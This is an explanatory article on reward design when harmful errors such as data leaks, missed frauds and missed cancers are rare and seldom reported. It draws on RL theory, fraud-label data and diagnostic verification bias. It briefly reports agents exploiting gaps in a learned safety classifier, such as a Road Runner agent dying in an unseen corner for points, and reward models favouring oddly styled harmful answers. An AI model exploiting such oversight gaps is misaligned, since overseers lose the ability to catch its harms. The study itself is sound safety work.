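# Reward design when the worst errors are rare and seldom detected

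## What is the problem when the worst errors rarely reach the feedback?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring the results of its actions with a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Reward design means deciding what the scores should be and where they should come from. For many tasks, feedback only needs to be right on average. In others, a small class of errors causes most of the harm, such as when a bank approves a fraudulent payment, a screening programme misses a cancer, or an office assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person. These errors are rare and often go unnoticed, so the training data contain almost no record of the outcomes that matter most. Developers have four main responses. They can penalise the errors more heavily in the training objective (cost-sensitive learning),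 sample dangerous cases more often and correct for the oversampling (importance weighting), construct such cases deliberately (adversarial data generation), or carefully check a sample of ordinary work (audit sampling).

### Policies, rewards and the four outcomes of a decision

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) introduces the vocabulary of RL with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At every step the thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing on or off at each temperature. At first it is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, or complete runs of the task, the algorithm shifts the policy towards the choices that brought more reward, until it becomes something like "heat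 whenever the room is below 70".

Language models fit the same scheme in a shortened form. The neural network is the policy, the whole response is the action, and one prompt with one response is an episode. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

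expected reward = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × reward for it)

Each outcome contributes its probability times its size to this average, so a loss of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 episodes counts as much as a loss of 0.1 in every episode.

Many of these decisions have only two answers, such as grant or refuse. By convention, a "positive" case is one where the thing sought is present, so here a positive case is a harmful one. The system is correct when it stops a harmful case (a true positive) or lets a harmless one through (a true negative). When it stops a harmless case (a false positive), somebody suffers a delay or an unnecessary biopsy. Treating a harmful case as harmless (a false negative) is usually the far more harmful error in fraud control, cancer screening and data protection. It is also harder to notice, because a fraud looks like any other sale when it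 is approved, whereas a customer whose card stops working will call the bank.

### Rare errors and unreported errors

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant handles 1,000,000 requests to share documents. One request in 10,000 leads to a leak of a confidential record, for a total of 100 leaks, and at first the assistant recognises none of them as harmful. Only one leak in 20, or 5 in total, appears in ordinary feedback (ratings, complaints and corrections). A completed task scores 1, a needless refusal scores −1 and a leak scores −1,000.

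Two separate scarcities are at work. The base rate, p, is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs: 100 in a million, or 0.0001. The detection probability, d, is the chance that an error, once made, shows up in the feedback: 5 in 100, or 0.05. Only their product reaches the learner:

- true expected loss from leaks: p × 1,000 = 0.1 per request
- loss in the feedback: p × d × 1,000 = 0.005 per request

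The other 95 leaks do not appear as gaps in the data. Each looks like a completed task, and each earns 1.

A low p and a low d cause different problems, though people often call both "rare". A low p makes the sample small. If every leak were detected, ten million requests would yield about 1,000 of them, and the estimated loss would settle near its true value of 0.1. A low d biases the estimate, so more data would make it settle near 0.005 instead.

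A bias of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose the developers could use a stricter policy that would stop all 100 leaks but cause 20,000 needless refusals. Each refusal loses the point for a completed task and incurs a one-point penalty, so the refusals lose 40,000 points in total. Avoiding the leaks saves 100,000 points, which makes the stricter policy better by 60,000. But the feedback includes only 5 of the leaks, so avoiding them appears to save only 5,000 points. The stricter policy therefore scores about 35,000 points worse, and even an algorithm that optimises this feedback perfectly will keep the policy that leaks.

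The obvious repair is to multiply the reported leaks by 20. That requires knowing d, and the feedback alone cannot supply it. Statisticians meet the same difficulty in positive-unlabelled learning, where some positive cases carry a label and everything else carries none. Medical records are a standard example: they list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, and a patient with no entry for diabetes may be healthy or may never have had a test. In such data, as Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, set out, the share of labelled cases equals the share of positives times the fraction of positives that get a label, which is p times d in other letters. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that a missing label has two possible explanations, a small class or a low labelling rate, and that the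 data cannot decide between them without further assumptions. Five reports in a million requests are compatible with very different assistants:

| Leaks per million requests | p | d | Reports | True loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000005 | 1 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 5 |

The assistant in the first row is nearly harmless, but the one in the last row causes damage equal to about five times the total value of the tasks it completes.

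Developers could break the tie by assuming that some recognisable group of cases contains only positives. If every request to send payroll files to an outside address is a leak, they can estimate d as the share of those requests that drew a report. This works only if d is the same for all leaks, which is doubtful. Whether a sick person gets a diagnosis depends on the severity of their symptoms and on their social position, and Bekker and Davis describe a class of problems in which the positives that most resemble negatives are the least likely to be labelled. Blatant leaks probably draw more reports than subtle ones. If half of the payroll leaks were reported, the developers would put d at 0.5 and conclude that the assistant had leaked 10 records when it had leaked 100.

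RL theory also distinguishes sparse rewards from unobserved ones. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, describes a learner (the "agent") that acts step by step in a changing environment and always observes its rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is part of a line of work that drops this last assumption. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a toy corridor to show why unobserved rewards are a harder problem than sparse ones. A coin at the near end of the corridor is worth a little and a coin at the far end a lot, but the agent finds out what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which gives a negative reward. A common exploration strategy, called optimism, is to assume that anything untried is excellent, try it, and let the reward correct the assumption. If the agent doesn't press the button, nothing corrects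 the assumption, so it keeps overvaluing both coins and taking the nearer, smaller one. Filling the rest of the corridor with frequent, informative rewards does not help, because the missing information is about the coins.

The sharing assistant is in a worse position than this agent, because nothing marks an unreported leak as missing feedback. Earlier convergence results for the corridor type of problem, which Parisi and colleagues summarise, assume a "truthful monitor" that gives the agent either the true reward or a mark for "unobservable". That agent therefore has a record of which rewards are missing.

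### Catastrophes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem for AI in May 2016 as "learning with catastrophes". A catastrophe is an event so bad that an agent's designers will not accept it even once. The agent goes through a sequence of episodes, and each produces a transcript of what it observed and did, together with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, such as a human analyst, can examine any transcript, including one of a made-up situation, and judge whether it is catastrophic. In real operation there is no time to consult the oracle, and the agent fails if it produces even one catastrophic transcript. A training method is measured by the probability of such a failure and the total reward if no failure occurs. The target is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

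The set-up makes the strong assumption that such a policy exists whatever the environment does. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, a hostile enough environment could cause a disaster regardless of the agent's choices, and no policy would qualify. Christiano's definition therefore counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. In the running example, a thousand completed tasks make up for one leak, so a leak is milder than a catastrophe, which nothing makes up for.

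Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, proposed a version in terms of bandits, which are learning problems where the learner chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options and observes the reward from each choice. The learner first explores in simulation or under supervision, where a catastrophic choice does no real damage, and then must commit to one option for deployment. An option's score is its reward minus a penalty of 1/τ times its chance of catastrophe, where τ is the risk tolerance. With a standard algorithm, the number of trials that guarantees a good choice grows with the square of (b + 1/τ), where b is the largest possible reward. With the assistant's numbers, b = 1 and a penalty of 1,000, the square is about 1,000,000, compared with 4 for an error with a penalty of 1. The square probably overstates the number of trials needed, because the bound doesn't use the fact that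 the acceptable catastrophe rate is close to zero, and testing a single option repeatedly would take a number of trials roughly proportional to the penalty. Even so, a larger penalty means more trials. To address this, Taylor proposed drawing the trials from a guess at where the dangerous cases lie, which is a form of importance weighting, while Christiano suggested having an adversary search for them.

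Both versions assume that anyone who examines a catastrophe during training will recognise it, so they set d to 1 for examined cases and focus on a low p. The literature on unlabelled positives starts from a low d. For a leaking assistant, both p and d are low, and a method that addresses one can fail to address the other.

*Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) later separated the tasks where this problem matters from those where it does not. It defines a situation as low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot matter much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Developers can then train on the cases that arise, accept poor performance for a while whenever conditions change, and retrain. The formal version has three quantities: ρ, the largest difference that a single decision can make; k, the delay before new data can influence the system; and T, the number of decisions.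 The goal is to lose no more than a constant times ρ × k × √T compared with a system that does what its designers want.

The assistant example shows how ρ affects that guarantee when T is 1,000,000 and both k and the constant are 1. If the assistant's worst error were refusing a task it should have completed, ρ would be 2 and the permitted loss 2,000 points, which is small compared with the million points on offer. With leaks, ρ is about 1,000 and the permitted loss is about a million points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Retraining after every thousand requests would make it a thousand times weaker still. Over a long enough run the bound does become small relative to the total, because √T grows more slowly than T, but the guarantee also assumes that the training signal is correct on average, which it isn't when feedback misses 19 leaks in 20.

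In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a draft argument from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build on the low-stakes idea to argue that an AI research agent would be safe to use inside a company. They treat "the deployment context is tolerant of some errors" as a claim that developers must defend, and they restrict the agent to an offline data centre to make that claim plausible. Their plan also uses a debate between AI systems to evaluate every answer and action during deployment, which is an expensive way to try to keep d high.

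For the opposite case, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, give the definition that later work has taken up. In a high-stakes setting, the system should perform well on average but must also avoid even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. They too assume that overseers can recognise a catastrophe when they examine one, but people might look closely at only a few tens of thousands of outputs in training and could never do so for hundreds of millions in use. They also note that a failure can escape notice just because its probability is low, even if the kind of case the system meets does not change. Their experiment, with a filter that had to keep injuries out of generated stories, tested whether a search for failures could make up for this.

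When a single failure is decisive, an average is a poor score because it lets later successes make up for the failure. A car cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards, as Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore define the score as the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, rather than a sum over rounds as in ordinary theory. An assistant that leaks once in 10,000 requests has a 37 percent chance of handling 10,000 requests without a leak, and practically no chance of handling a million without one.

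In one model of this problem, the learner never observes its payoffs and can only ask a mentor what to do. In general, any algorithm in this model provably either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and advice about one case carries over to similar ones, then both the learner's rate of asking and the gap between its performance and the mentor's can fall towards zero.

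## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning stop learning about rare errors?

Even if users reported every leak, so that d were 1, leaks would still be rare. Ordinary RL would learn about them slowly, and more slowly as the assistant improved, because of how the standard algorithms turn rewards into changes in the policy.

### The policy gradient, term by term

Most RL for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly nudge the network's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y, r(y) for its reward, and J for the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all outputs. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the direction of steepest increase (the gradient, ∇) is

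∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

The last form is an average over the policy's own outputs, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling. Most algorithms also subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward, from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1, and it reduces the noise. A batch of N sampled outputs then gives the update

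(1/N) × Σ over the sampled y of (r(y) − b) × ∇log π(y)

Each sampled output contributes one term. The factor ∇log π(y) is the change in parameters that makes y more likely, and the advantage, r(y) − b, determines whether the update makes that change or the opposite one, and how large it is. If a leak that scores −1,000 is in the batch, its term pushes its probability down strongly. A leak outside the batch has no term. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that its probability can still fall indirectly, when other outputs gain probability or when training suppresses a similar output and the network generalises.

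Drawing more samples does not fully solve this, because the exact gradient also contains the output's probability, π(y). In the simplest kind of policy, each output has one adjustable score, or logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The exact gradient for an output's logit is π(y) × (r(y) − J). When the assistant leaks once in 10,000 requests, J is about 0.9 and the gradient for the leak's logit is 0.0001 × (−1,000.9), or about −0.1. When it leaks once in 100,000 requests, the gradient is only about −0.01. Each halving of the leak rate therefore takes about twice as many steps as the one before. If going from 100 leaks per million to 50 takes 1,000 steps, going from 100 to 1 takes about 99,000.

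Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax policies always slow down in this way. For large enough t, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at least a constant divided by t, even with exact gradients. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, makes it converge exponentially fast to a slightly different optimum. But the guaranteed speed depends on the policy's smallest action probability, which is tiny when one of the actions is a rare error.

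Zhao and colleagues measured the slowdown in DistilGPT2, a small language model, which they trained to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could compute exactly the total probability of all completions containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Two standard algorithms reduced that probability quickly at first, then hardly any further. A method that deliberately samples low-reward outputs reached a much lower probability with almost the same average reward, so comparing average rewards would not have revealed the difference.

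Some algorithms get no signal from most of their samples. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method for language models, draws a group of responses to each prompt. It sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. As *Where RL Breaks* (2026) notes, the advantages are zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. At the running example's original reporting rate, a response has a 5 in a million chance of being a reported leak, so only about one in 25,000 groups of eight contains one. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size. A single reported leak in a group with seven completed tasks gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1,000 points or 10.

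Methods without this division have a related weakness. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero when the standard deviation of its rewards is small. With a penalty of 1,000, the standard deviation of the assistant's rewards is about 2.2, even if feedback shows only 5 leaks in a million. If the developers clip rewards to between −1 and 1, a common way to stabilise training, it drops to about 0.004. Optimisers that rescale the gradient do not fix this, because they rescale it for the whole batch, so such prompts still contribute little compared with the others.

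The safe alternative to a leak may also be rare. RL learns how to act in a state only from the continuations it samples there. If the assistant never stops to check a look-alike email address, no reward can reinforce the check. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with exceptionally good outputs: once they become unlikely enough, the policy seldom samples them again, and further improvement becomes difficult.

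### The signal from a rare event

Even when a leak does enter a batch, its effect has to stand out from the noise. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, put a limit on this. They were concerned with rare successes on hard tasks, but the algebra is the same for rare failures. Suppose that the reward is zero unless some event of probability e occurs. Pick any direction in the space of parameters, and let Z be one sample's contribution to the gradient in that direction. Z is zero without the event, so its mean is e times its mean given the event, and the mean of Z² is likewise e times its mean given the event. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the mean divided by the square root of the mean square:

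signal-to-noise = √e × |mean of Z given the event| / √(mean of Z² given the event) ≤ √e

The inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

With 5 reported leaks in a million requests, the signal-to-noise ratio for one request is at most √e, or about 0.002. Averaging over N requests multiplies the ratio by √N, so a batch of 1,000 requests reaches at most 0.07. The signal cannot match the noise until about 200,000 requests, whereas 10,000 requests would be enough if every leak were visible. A larger penalty doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies the signal and the noise equally.

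The lemma assumes that the reward is exactly zero outside the event, that all samples come from one fixed policy, and that the algorithm is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, with no baseline. The assistant earns 1 for a completed task, so the bound applies to the leak penalty alone. A well-chosen baseline could improve on the bound, because completed tasks would then also provide information about leaks. With the usual baseline, the average reward, they provide almost none, because that average is so close to 1 here. Training also changes the policy, which makes the problem worse. At 10 leaks per million requests, with one in 20 reported, there is on average one reported leak every 2 million requests instead of every 200,000.

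Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that improbable outputs have little influence even without sampling noise. They compared two training runs with exact gradients and the same starting policy, whose rewards differ only on a certain set of outputs. If the starting policy gives that set a low enough probability, the two policies stay within a small total variation distance ε of each other up to a training time T, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε.

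They call reward errors on such outputs benign, because the errors barely change the result of training. This is a problem for rare catastrophes, since correcting the reward would barely change the result either. A small total variation distance can also hide a large harm. A model that never leaks can be within 0.0001 of the assistant, which leaks 100 times per million.

However, the guarantee is weak for long training runs. It requires the set's starting probability to be at most 2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)), where Δ is the largest difference in reward and B is the length of the longest feature vector (the list of numbers by which the policy represents an output). With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 2, the maximum on the paper's reward scale, a set with a starting probability of 0.0001 meets this condition only until T is about 0.46. In a longer run, the policy could therefore respond to the rare outputs.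 The proof also covers only a single prompt and a simple policy whose logits are linear in the features.

### Forgetting a catastrophe by avoiding it

A neural network can also lose what it has already learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), then a leading method for playing Atari games. A DQN learns from the agent's stored experience to predict the long-run reward of each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, new examples of it stop arriving, and the old ones are deleted or become a vanishing share of the stored experience. As the network keeps training on everything else, its predictions about the dangerous situation drift, and the agent eventually repeats the mistake.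 A large penalty cannot prevent this once the examples that include it are gone.

The game Adventure Seeker demonstrates this problem. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge. The solution is to turn back above a certain height. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it began to move right every time, so it kept dying.

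Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network, the fear network, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. The algorithm keeps the dangerous states permanently, which is practical because they are few. It multiplies the predicted probability by a constant, λ, and subtracts the result from the DQN's learning target. In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with this penalty stopped dying within 14 runs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε, assuming the fear network is accurate.

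Results on Atari games were mixed. In Seaquest, the penalty raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise catastrophes after they happen, and the agent must pass through a danger zone some steps before them. In a pole-balancing game, a warning five steps ahead came too late, and the researchers used 20. Replaying catastrophic states more often, without predicting danger, did not help. A leaking assistant fits these conditions poorly because most of its leaks go unrecognised and a single click can turn an ordinary request into a leak.

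Policy-gradient agents forget as well. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Pong and counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle came too close to the bottom of the screen. Agents kept causing catastrophes even when the penalty exceeded the most they could earn in a game. To find out why, the researchers blocked the catastrophes and counted attempts. A trained agent made 0.012 attempts per game while it continued to learn and 0.003 with learning switched off. It made none when learning was off and it always took its most probable action. Always taking the most probable action did not help while learning continued. In an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

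In the same experiment, examples of catastrophes became scarce as the agent learned to avoid them. Early in training, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and a person needed about four hours to label 120 catastrophes. Later, the share fell to about one in 100,000, and labelling the same number would have taken 110 days.

These were small networks that learned games from scratch, so the results do not show how often a large language model forgets in this way. Language model training often penalizes the policy for moving far from the starting model. This limits drift, but it also keeps the policy close to a model that may already leak.

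### Why a learned reward model does not remove the problem

A reward model can score every output, including leaks that no user noticed, and developers can train it on examples that the policy seldom produces. But it may not make up for the shortage of reports, because its errors can be concentrated in the cases that are rare in its own training data.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues analysed this gap in a paper for the 2025 ICML machine learning conference. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. They show that a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy's behaviour makes up a smaller share of the data than the permitted average error. A reward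 model can then be badly wrong about that behaviour while being right about almost everything else.

Suppose leaks make up one in 10,000 of the reward model's training examples. The model scores each leak slightly above a completed task and scores everything else correctly. Its score for a leak is off by about the full range of the rewards, but its average error is only 0.01 percent of that range. The policy that maximises this reward leaks at every opportunity.

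A small enough average error guarantees safety, but how small depends on the probability of the rarest case in the data. If that probability is 0.0001 and developers accept a regret of 0.1, the bound requires an average error below about 0.000007 of the reward range. A regret of 0.1 would still allow the assistant to leak in about one request in ten. When there are enough unrelated ways to behave badly, no data distribution is safe. With a permitted error of 0.001, a thousand such ways are enough, since at least one of them must make up no more than a thousandth of any dataset. Fluri and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers dangerous questions in an odd style, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Training data will contain very few harmful answers in that style, so a reward model could favour them by mistake.

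They stress that this is a worst-case analysis. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how far this mechanism explains the failures people see in practice. They also consider a policy that has fully optimised the learned reward, whereas Shang and colleagues consider training for a limited time from a given starting point. So a mistaken reward for an output that the policy almost never produces may have little effect in a short run but become dangerous under longer optimisation.

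Saunders and colleagues saw something similar with a learned safety classifier. They trained it on a person's decisions to block fatal moves in the game Road Runner, so that it could take over the blocking. Deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and die there for extra points, presumably because the classifier's training data included nothing like that position. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Twenty minutes of correcting labels, followed by retraining, cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

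### When similar errors help

The case for ordinary RL is that a network does not learn about each output separately. If the assistant gets a penalty for sending a salary list to the wrong person, the same update may make it less likely to send out a medical file. Shang and colleagues give the exact form of this effect for their simple policies. The push on an output's logit is the sum of two parts:

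- its own probability × its own advantage × the squared length of its feature vector
- for every other output, that output's probability × its advantage × the similarity between the two (the dot product of their feature vectors)

The second part, the push from other outputs, can be far larger. Suppose one kind of leak occurs once in a million requests, and all feature vectors have length 1. The leak's own part is about 0.000001 × (−1,000), or −0.001. Suppose also that one request in 100 ends with a harmless wrong attachment, which users do report and which scores 10 points below average. These mistakes have a total weight of −0.1, and completed tasks have a weight of about +0.1, because advantages weighted by probability sum to zero. If the leak's similarity is 0.5 to the wrong attachments and 0.2 to the completed tasks, the net push from other outputs is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.03,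 thirty times the leak's own part.

If the two similarities are swapped, the push is +0.03, and training makes the leak more likely. Generalisation therefore helps when the rare error is more similar to common errors that the feedback penalises than to successful work. A careless attachment probably meets that condition, but a well-written reply to an impostor may not, because everything except the recipient looks like a completed task.

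The variety of the reported errors also matters. Song and colleagues show that even when rare events do occur, the reward signal from them can be concentrated in a few directions of the network's internal representation and barely affect the others. The assistant may learn a good deal about payroll files from five reports about them, but little about impostors. And if users never notice the subtle leaks, each one earns a reward of 1, so training rewards the outputs most similar to a subtle leak.

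## Why do most errors never enter the record?

Of the assistant's 100 leaks, 95 never appear in the feedback. The wrong recipient may never open the file, may open it and say nothing, or may complain after the next training run has begun. Suppose people notice one leak in five and report half of those, and half of the reports arrive in time. Then d = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so moderate losses at each step can together hide almost all the leaks.

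### From 10,000 frauds to 2,300 labels

Card payments go through a similar chain, with well-defined steps. The bank that issued the card (the issuer) approves or declines the payment. If an approved payment was fraudulent, the cardholder may dispute it and the issuer may report it as fraud. That report becomes a label for training the network's fraud model. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a paper from Mastercard, follows 10,000 frauds among a million payments in a hypothetical month.

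| What happens to the frauds | Lost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All true frauds | | 10,000 |
| The issuer declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The label arrives too late for training | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The label is wrong | about 200 | about 2,300 |

The 4,000 declined frauds are successes, but they disappear from the data because a declined payment seldom leads to a dispute. A new model trained only on approved payments would have few examples of the frauds that the old model recognised best. It might let them through, much as the game-playing agents forgot dangers they had learned to avoid.

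An error may go unreported because the cardholder overlooks a small charge, the amount falls below the issuer's reporting threshold, or the issuer lacks the staff to file a report and absorbs the loss.

Labels arrive late because of cross-border disputes, slow issuers and merchants who contest claims. At the arrival rate that Dhama assumes for a typical card network, half of the labels arrive within 23 days and 90 percent within about 77 days. For instant payments, which have no comparable dispute process, the assumed median is 139 days. Developers of an uncorrected model would have to wait almost a year for adequate labels, while fraud patterns change from week to week.

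Finally, a label can be wrong. An issuer may record a genuine fraud as a dispute with a merchant. A legitimate payment may be labelled as fraud because the cardholder forgot the purchase or dishonestly disputed it. Dhama suggests that in a typical network 3 to 8 percent of the labels for genuine frauds may be "legitimate", and 5 to 15 percent of those for legitimate payments may be "fraud".

The errors in this example are the 6,000 frauds that the issuer approved, so d is 2,300 / 6,000, or about 0.38, far better than the assistant's 0.05. But developers who count every payment without a fraud label as legitimate will find only 2,300 frauds among about 960,000 observed payments, a rate of 0.24 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent. The frauds they find are also unusual, because most of the labels come from obvious frauds and diligent issuers.

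### Why more data does not remove the bias

The developers could instead set aside every payment whose true status they don't know and calculate the fraud rate from the rest. Dhama proves that this naive estimate is still biased whenever the riskiness of a payment is correlated with its chance of getting a label. Write f for the probability that a given kind of payment is fraudulent, and q for the probability that its label gets through authorisation, reporting and delay. If the labels themselves are correct, then

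bias = covariance of f and q / average of q

The covariance is negative when risky payments are less likely to get labels. Suppose that 900,000 ordinary payments have a fraud rate of 0.5 percent and 100,000 risky ones have a rate of 5.5 percent, so the overall rate is 1 percent. If labels arrive for 90 percent of the ordinary payments and 30 percent of the risky ones, the labelled data contain 840,000 payments and 5,700 frauds, a rate of 0.68 percent. The formula gives the same gap, since −0.0027 / 0.84 is about −0.0032. As with the unreported leaks, more data would not help, because the estimate would still be 0.68 percent with ten times as many payments.

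The bias can go in either direction. Declining risky payments makes the measured fraud rate too low. The measured rate is too high if issuers put more effort into reporting large frauds or process clear-cut ones faster. An estimate can therefore be about right only because two biases cancel, and become wrong as soon as an issuer changes its policy.

Fraudsters who know where labels arrive slowest can also concentrate their attacks there, for example on cross-border payments or on banks with slow reporting systems. They can do this without knowing how the fraud model works. Uneven delays are therefore a weakness that the average delay does not reveal. Similarly, an attacker targeting the assistant might pick an office where nobody reviews what the assistant has sent.

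### Learning the truth about only one decision

Losing labels at authorisation is an instance of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The standard example is bail, where the court learns whether a defendant returns for trial or commits another crime only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem also arises outside criminal justice, wherever a decision screens people in or out.

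When lenders reject applicants, they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that some applicants also turn down the loans they are offered, perhaps for reasons the lender has not recorded. A model trained on the remaining loans can estimate how often approved applicants who accepted their loans default, but it does not directly estimate how often applicants in general would default. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about predictions learned from human decisions.

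The problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. If a new model would grant a loan that the old process refused, the test data don't show whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Which errors stay hidden depends on which decision reveals the outcome. Courts and lenders learn the outcome after they grant bail or a loan, so their hidden errors are needless refusals. An insurer usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates, and a doctor learns whether a patient has cancer mainly by following up a suspicious test, so their hidden errors are false negatives. With the assistant, both kinds of error tend to stay hidden, because a refusal does not show whether sharing would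 have been safe, and a leak usually looks like a completed task.

Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting", after the paper *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000). A learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but only tasting reveals what the apple was like. The mathematics is the same if tasting stands for flagging a request for inspection and a good apple stands for a leak.

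Suppose that just one kind of request is harmful, out of an unlimited number of kinds, and the learner does not know which. With full feedback, it could approve everything until the first harm and then block that kind, making only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it learns whether a request was harmful only if it flags that request. If it approves everything, it never discovers the harmful kind, so it has to flag some requests that look harmless.

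If it flags each of T requests with probability c, it raises at most about c × T false alarms. It also misses about 1/c harmful requests before it catches one. The sum is smallest when c = 1/√T, which gives 2√T mistakes, or 2,000 in a million requests. This agrees with the general upper bound that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved:

expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

Here M₊ and M₋ are the maximum numbers of false positives and false negatives that a given learner would make with full feedback. In the example, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1. Losing full feedback adds mistakes only through the false negatives, because the learner always finds out about a false positive. If one kind of request were harmless and all the others harmful, the learner could start by flagging everything and would still make only one mistake.

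In a later paper, also called *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) studied a learner choosing from a set of possible rules, one of which is exactly right. They showed that, for any such set, the number of mistakes in the worst sequence of T requests stays bounded, grows like √T, or grows like T. With full feedback, the √T case does not occur.

These results count both kinds of mistake equally and allow an adversary to choose the requests. When harm is rare, random flagging finds it very slowly. If the assistant's developers inspected one request in 1,000 at random, they would expect to catch one leak in every ten million requests.

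### Medical tests and the patients nobody checks

Medical researchers call the distortion from such one-sided data verification bias. It arises when they measure a test's accuracy but check mostly the positive results against the truth, because the definitive check, often a biopsy, is too invasive or expensive to perform on everyone. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, explain that accuracy figures based only on the checked patients overstate sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the test flags, and understate specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears.

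Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have a cancer, and that a test flags 50 of them along with 400 healthy people. Its sensitivity is 50 percent and its specificity 96 percent. If doctors check everyone who tests positive but only one in ten of the others, they will find about 5 of the 50 missed cancers and confirm that about 950 people who tested negative are healthy. Among the people they checked, the sensitivity appears to be 50/55, or 91 percent, and the specificity 950/1,350, or 70 percent. The test therefore appears to miss only 9 percent of cancers when it actually misses half, and a missed cancer is the more dangerous error.

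Day and colleagues studied a trial that compared three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the 403 men with complete results, 221 were negative on all three tests, and only one of these had a biopsy. He was chosen because separate software had spotted a lesion in his scan, not at random. Methods that correct for verification bias assume that the negatives with a biopsy resemble those without one, so here they would have to draw a conclusion about 220 men from one unusual case. For this reason, Day and colleagues repeat an earlier recommendation to check a random share of negative results.

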